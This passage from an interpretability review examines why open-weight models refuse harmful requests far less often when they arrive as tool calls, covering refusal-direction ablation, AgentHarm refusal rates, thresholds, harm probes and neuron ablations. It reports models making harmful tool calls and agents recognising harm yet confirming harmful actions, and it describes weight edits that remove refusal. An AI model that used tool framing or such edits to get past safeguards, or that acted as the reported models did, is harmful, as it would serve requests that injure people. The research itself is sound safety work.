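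The same direction can also have different effects depending on how researchers remove it. The edit to OLMo's weights eliminated refusal, but when Reblitz-Richardson subtracted a refusal direction from the activations at a single layer, refusal of harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. Thirty-three of 100 requests changed from compliance to refusal, and 17 changed the other way. The resulting text was coherent, and subtracting random directions changed none of the outcomes. The two experiments drew on the same set of harmful requests but changed different layers and used different testing setups, so "removing the refusal direction" can refer to quite different interventions.

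One possible reason for the increase is that a score of zero isn't neutral. Suppose harmless requests normally score around −6 along the direction, harmful requests score around −3, and the model refuses above −2. Subtracting the direction sets every score to zero, which is above the threshold, so the model would refuse more often. Researchers can avoid this by setting the score to the harmless average $m$ instead:

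$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r} + m\,\hat{r}.$$

This explanation would account for OLMo's new refusals but not for the 17 requests it newly carried out. Other layers may have responded in complicated ways to activations unlike those produced in training. When an ablation produces abnormal activations, its effect may reveal more about how the model handles disruption than about how it normally refuses. Random ablations help detect general fragility, but they don't guarantee that the chosen ablation leaves the model in a normal state.

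A component can also be important even if removing it has no effect. Prakash and colleagues (2026), whose work Joad and colleagues summarize, found "hydra" features for refusal, which stay inactive unless researchers suppress earlier features. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal exceeds 3. The main component supplies 4, and a backup supplies 3.5, but only when the main component fails. Removing the main component leaves 3.5 and removing the backup leaves 4, so the model still refuses and each component looks irrelevant. The model stops refusing only when researchers remove both.

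Backup components could also make a shared route look like separate ones. If the backup in this example worked only in conversation, removing the main component would end refusal in tool calls but not in conversation. This would look like damage to a route used only for tool calls, even though both formats normally depend on the main component. Researchers can check for this by measuring which components become more active after an ablation and then removing those too.

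## A combined test: the same requests in conversation and as tool calls

Ablation is most informative about a format gap when researchers also measure refusal and internal harm on the same requests. Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven combined these three methods in September 2026. In their study, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in conversation and 10% of the same requests as tool calls.

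### Five prompts for each request

They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues also used. AgentHarm has 176 harmful requests and 176 benign ones involving similar tasks, and each request comes with the functions a model would need to carry it out.

In the reference condition, the researchers asked the model for a prose answer and offered no tools. In the second condition, agentic framing, they added a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, although it had none. In two further conditions, they made the tools visible but still asked for prose, and in one of these they also used the system prompt to tell the model in general terms to act through tools. In the last condition, tool action, they explicitly told the model to carry out the request with the tools. They used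 three wordings of each final instruction and sampled eight replies per wording.

| Model | Prose, no tools | Agentic framing | Tools visible | Tools visible, general instruction to use them | Told to act with tools | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 84.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 67.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 43.4 points |
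| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 28.4 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 27.3 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 20.4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 15.5 points |

Describing the model as an agent had no consistent effect. Refusal fell in all eight models when the tools were visible, even though the prompt still asked for prose. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, or 35% to 88% when the system prompt also encouraged tool use. An explicit order to act is therefore not the only cause of the gap.

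Whenever tools were visible, only a call to one of the harmful functions counted as compliance. A harmful answer written in prose would not have counted, so refusal may have fallen further than the middle columns show. Many models made harmful calls even when the prompt asked for prose. In conversation, a safety classifier judged the replies instead. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in scoring, along with small differences in wording, could explain part of the gap, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fall of 84 points.

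### Llama-3.1-8B against Ministral-3-8B

In conversation, Llama-3.1-8B refuses more often than Ministral-3-8B (94.1% versus 72.5%). When the prompt tells them to act with tools, Ministral refuses more often than Llama (45.4% versus 9.6%). This crossover means the models can't differ only in how much they have of a single safety resource that affects refusal the same way in both models. Both models refuse less often with tools, so the crossover isn't a double dissociation.

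A single harm signal in each model could produce all four refusal rates if the threshold for refusing varied. In signal detection theory, Llama would refuse 94.1% of harmful requests with a threshold 1.56 standard deviations below their average evidence of harm, and 9.6% with a threshold 1.30 standard deviations above it. Ministral's thresholds would be 0.60 below its average and 0.12 above.

| Model | Threshold in conversation | Threshold with tools | Rise |
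|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.56 | 1.30 | 2.86 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The fit shows that the crossover doesn't require separate routes. It isn't evidence for this account, because an account with a free threshold for every rate could fit any four numbers.

The more basic obstacle is that Meta and Mistral trained these models separately, on different data. The assumption of universality therefore fails, and the crossover cannot reveal a shared architecture.

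The size of the crossover also depends on which refusals are counted. In conversation, 65% of Llama's replies to harmful requests were refusals without a stated reason, and only 29% were refusals that mentioned harm. For Ministral, 69.5% were refusals that mentioned harm. If only refusals that mention harm counted in conversation, Ministral would do better than Llama in both formats and the crossover would disappear. But a bare "I can't help with that" is still a refusal, so counting both kinds seems more sensible.

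Ministral's conversational rate is less certain than Llama's. Rodríguez and colleagues had a second judge regrade 40 of each model's replies. It agreed with the first judge on 35 of Llama's but only 27 of Ministral's.

The researchers also ran a version of the benchmark in which models could take several actions in a row. Llama ended 31.6% of harmful tasks with a refusal, compared with 7.5% on the same requests in a single exchange. Ministral's rate was 40.0%, compared with 39.3%. The gap between the two models' refusal rates with tools was therefore 8 points instead of 32, although the two setups also differed in their prompts and tools.

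### Harm directions in the two formats

To find out whether the models still represented harm, Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction for each format. They used activations from just before the first token of the reply, in the deepest layer they examined. They then tested each direction on requests they had not used to compute it.

The direction from conversation had an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913 on tool requests, depending on the model (0.5 is chance). The direction from tool requests worked similarly well on conversation, with AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.941. Much of the information about harm was therefore present in both formats.

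In all eight models, the direction computed from tool requests separated harmful from benign tool requests less well than the conversational direction separated conversational ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.892 instead of 0.947, which corresponds to a drop in discriminability from 2.29 to 1.75. If the scores of harmful requests had fallen by that much and the refusal threshold had stayed the same, a refusal rate of 94% would have dropped to about 85%, not to 10%. Poorer separation therefore explains only a small part of Llama's gap in refusal, provided that refusal depends on something close to this score.

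The two directions differed, however, with cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71 (angles of about 77 to 45 degrees). Directions computed from different halves of the requests in a single format had similarities of 0.94 to 0.99, so random error explains little of the difference. The two formats' directions diverged more in later layers.

Directions this far apart can still rank requests similarly. For example, if harmful requests scored higher than benign ones on two unrelated internal features, a direction along either feature would separate the two groups, even though the directions are perpendicular.

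An angle this large can arise without any change of format. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used the same conversational prompts to compute two harm directions in each of four small models, one from the highest activations across the prompt's tokens and one from the last token's activations. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests well when applied to the other kind of activation, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to how the activations are read, rather than the model's unique harm feature.

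The similarity between the harm directions in the two formats also predicted the fall in refusal poorly. Gemma-4-12B had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 but the smallest fall, while Qwen3-32B had a similarity of 0.61 and the second-largest fall. If differences between the directions caused the fall, models with less similar directions should have tended to show larger falls.

Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the main measurements on 250 requests to send someone a third party's private information. Qwen3-8B refused 86.4% of these in conversation and none as tool calls, but a harm direction perfectly separated the harmful tool requests from the benign ones. However, the benign requests included an explicit instruction to keep private or confidential information out of the message, and the direction could have separated the two groups by that wording alone. The result looks like an extreme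 case of a model detecting harm and failing to act on it, but this difference in wording could also explain it.

### Refusal at the same harm score

Comparing requests with similar harm scores across the two formats gives the most direct evidence about thresholds. In the tool format, refusal was rare at low scores and then rose almost in a single step. In conversation, the models refused most harmful requests at every score. For the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in conversation than with tools. The difference was smaller for the third with the highest scores.

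The researchers defined the threshold as the score at which a model refuses half the time. In all eight models, it was higher for tool calls than in conversation. This supports the different-threshold explanation over a weaker signal alone, because a weaker signal would lower the scores without changing how often a model refuses at a given score.

In five of the eight models, the conversational threshold was below the scores of all the harmful requests in the dataset, so Rodríguez and colleagues could show that it was lower than the tool threshold, but not how much lower. The models' refusals of benign requests also suggest a low threshold in conversation. Without tools, the models refused between 23% (Ministral) and 61% (GPT-OSS-20B) of benign requests, counted the same way as in the table of refusal rates. However, they may have refused some of these requests because they could not perform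 the requested actions.

Comparing scores across formats assumes a given score means the same thing in both. In the seven models other than GPT-OSS-20B, 81% to 100% of requests scored lower on a shared harm direction when they came with tools. Relative to the normal spread of scores, this shift was about as large as the shift along a typical random direction, so it was not specific to harm.

A shift of this sort would make the difference in thresholds look too small. Suppose refusal starts at a score of 1 in conversation and 3 with tools, and tool descriptions lower every score by 1 for reasons unrelated to harm. A tool request that scores 3 would have scored 4 in conversation, so the real difference is 3, not 2. Alternatively, later layers may respond to the lowered score as they would to any other low score. The weaker signal and the higher threshold would then both reduce refusal, even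 if activations moved just as far in directions unrelated to harm.

It is less clear that the score measures harm. Rodríguez and colleagues read it at the end of the prompt, where earlier studies found that activations mostly track the model's decision. In the KU Leuven data, the harm and refusal directions were also nearly parallel, with 76% to 97% of the maximum similarity that noise in the estimates allowed. The score may therefore partly reflect a decision to refuse that is already forming. A different threshold on such a score would place much of the gap late in the model's processing, but it would not establish that the model judged the request equally harmful in both formats. A different threshold would also fit the separate-stages reading if tools disturb the second stage.

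Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weaker harm signal explains the unsafe tool calls. They ran harmful tool requests and set the score along the harm direction to its value for the matching chat request. If the lower score were the only cause, most unsafe calls should have disappeared.

| Model | Unsafe calls that the change prevented |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% |
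| Command R 7B | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% |

In four of the five models, most unsafe calls remained, as we would expect if the threshold were higher with tools. Gemma was the exception, but it made few unsafe calls to begin with, and nearly all of its improvement came from making no call at all. The intervention changed one direction at one layer, so some of the lost signal may have been elsewhere. The direction was also a doubtful measure of refusal in Qwen and Gemma, since removing it made them refuse more often in chat.

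Rodríguez and colleagues found that, among requests a model refused in both formats, refusal was generally easier to disrupt with tools than in conversation. Either a weaker signal or a higher threshold would predict this.

### Removing each format's own neurons

The ablation experiment tested whether the two formats rely on different neurons. Rodríguez and colleagues examined the MLP neurons in four consecutive late layers. They calculated how much each neuron added along a harm direction common to both formats, and subtracted its average for benign requests from its average for harmful ones. Call this difference $\Delta s_j$ for neuron $j$. They then ranked the neurons by

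$$q_j = \big|\Delta s_j^{\text{tool}}\big| - \big|\Delta s_j^{\text{conversation}}\big|.$$

Neurons at the top of the ranking contributed more to the harm score with tools, and neurons at the bottom contributed more in conversation. The researchers ablated between 200 and 8,000 neurons from one end or the other, setting each to its average value for benign requests in the same format. They then measured how far the final-layer harm score fell on requests they had not used for the ranking.

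The table gives the results for 8,000 neurons, about 14% of those in the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each number compares the effect of removing a format's own neurons with the effect of removing the other format's. It is the average difference across requests, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. A positive number means the format's own neurons mattered more to its harm score.

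| Model | Harm score in conversation | Harm score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.96 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.48 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.73 | 1.57 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.17 | −0.10 |

The first seven models are dense, so every token passes through all the neurons in a layer. In these models, each format's own neurons mattered more to its harm score than the other format's neurons did. The same was true with 800 and 3,200 neurons. With 200 neurons, the result for tools was unclear in the two Qwen models. A format's own neurons also mattered more than a random set that matched the tool neurons by layer and overall contribution.

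This is much better evidence than the comparison of Llama with Ministral because it is a crossover between two lesions in the same model. Differences in training or severity can't explain it, so the neurons' contributions to the harm score must differ between formats in more than overall strength.

That result does not establish separate routes to refusal, because the researchers measured how the ablation changed the harm score but not whether it changed refusal. In their threshold results, most models refused harmful requests in conversation even at the lowest scores, which suggests that an ablation could lower the score considerably without ending many refusals.

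Nawal and colleagues did measure behavior, but they steered models along a direction instead of removing neurons. They extracted a refusal direction from prompts without tools and added it when models were about to decide whether to make a web request. Compared with a random direction, it reduced calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. In those three models, refusing in words and refusing to make a call therefore seem to share some of the later computation. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction increased calls by 12 points, which is hard to explain if both formats share a refusal signal.

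### Two sets of neurons or one continuum

The two sets of neurons are distinct because they come from opposite ends of one ranking, and they would be distinct even if the neurons formed no groups. For example, suppose there are 16 neurons, each contributing 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the harm score in each format (conversation and tools), with one neuron for every combination. The total is 24 in each format. Nine of the 16 neurons contribute to both formats, and the neurons don't divide into two groups.

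Suppose we rank the neurons as Rodríguez and colleagues did and remove the three at either end. The three at the tool end contribute 3, 3 and 2 with tools and 0, 1 and 0 in conversation.

| Neurons removed | Loss in conversation | Loss with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Three from the tool end | 1 | 8 |
| Three from the conversation end | 8 | 1 |
| Three others with similar total contributions | 4 | 5 |

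The result is a clear crossover, and each format's own neurons also matter more than the matched set. Choosing damage from opposite ends of a continuum is enough to produce this result, as with Shallice's patients who lost different parts of the visual field. Testing on new requests does not rule out a continuum, because it shows only that the neurons' preferences are stable, which they would also be in a continuum.

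The neurons' real contributions differ greatly between formats. In the dense models, the rank correlation between contributions in conversation and with tools was 0.11 to 0.45, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 between two halves of the requests in one format. Whether the neurons divide into two groups depends on those in the middle of the ranking, which the ablation left intact. If most neurons contributed to only one format, few in the middle would contribute substantially to both.

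The dissociation also seems to have little to do with the size of the gap in refusal. It appeared in Gemma-4-12B, where refusal fell by 15.5 points, and in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell by 84.4. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the effects across models, because 8,000 neurons are a different share of each model's total, but the presence of format-specific neurons still does not predict a large difference in behavior.

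### Attention heads

A similar experiment with attention heads gave no consistent dissociation. The researchers removed 4 or 16 heads from the same late layers and made 28 comparisons in the dense models. In eight of them, removing the other format's heads lowered the harm score more than removing the format's own. In six, removing random heads had a larger effect than removing the selected ones. Other heads may have compensated for the missing ones, so the result does not show that the formats use the same heads.

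Late layers may also be the wrong place to look for heads that detect harm. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 pretrained models with versions trained further. They measured how much each layer's attention and MLP added to the separation between harmful and harmless requests, and how much each shifted the model towards words that begin a refusal. Attention in early layers contributed most to the separation, while the MLPs, especially in late layers, contributed most to refusal words when the request was harmful.

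If the KU Leuven models work the same way, their late neurons may have been producing refusal as much as representing harm. The ablation would then have tested the later of two stages, even though it measured a harm score. The null result for late heads would leave open whether the formats use different heads to detect harm earlier. The selective effect would be evidence that the formats produce refusal through partly different neurons. That would be closer to separate routes than a difference in harm detection would be. But Weng and colleagues did not compare formats, and only measuring refusal after the ablation could confirm this interpretation.

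### Reasoning and the mixture-of-experts model

Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so their results may not apply to agents that reason before acting. *SEAM* (2026) suggests that reasoning can change the way an agent fails. It tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks that were harmful because of a fact about a person. Without reasoning, in 98.8% of the harmful runs, the agent never mentioned that fact before confirming the action. With reasoning, agents often connected the fact to the action but confirmed the action anyway. The first failure resembles overlooking evidence of harm, and the second resembles recognizing the evidence but failing to act on it.

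Reasoning may have less effect on where refusal arises. Weng and colleagues also studied six Qwen models in conversation with reasoning on. Harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs' push towards refusal was weak until the answer began. With reasoning off, the push was also concentrated at the start of the answer. Experiments without reasoning may therefore reveal how a model produces its final refusal, at least when it answers in prose.

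GPT-OSS-20B is the only mixture-of-experts model in the KU Leuven study, meaning that it sends each token through only some of its neurons. Its refusal rate fell with tools too, by 20.4 points, but the neuron experiment showed no consistent dissociation. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the unclear results to this architecture, because the effect of removing neurons can depend on a token's path through the model.

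Another possible explanation is that the researchers measured too early. GPT-OSS-20B writes a passage of reasoning before it answers or calls a tool, and they took their measurements before the first token of that passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that this model's decision to refuse emerged gradually during its reasoning. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* gives similar evidence for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, where it distinguishes a direction for harm before the reasoning from a separate refusal direction. Either way, GPT-OSS-20B shows that a model can have a clear format gap without a detectable split between neurons.

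### Where the gap might come from

Rodríguez and colleagues studied only finished models, so they could not tell which stage of training created the gap. Weng and colleagues found that harm was already easy to detect in pretrained models, and that further training mainly strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal. If the gap lies in how models turn detected harm into refusal, later training is therefore a more likely source than pretraining.

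Nawal and colleagues trained models on 80 written refusals, none involving tools. The training carried over to tool calls in three of the models, lowering harmful calls by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Text-only safety training could therefore affect the size of the gap.
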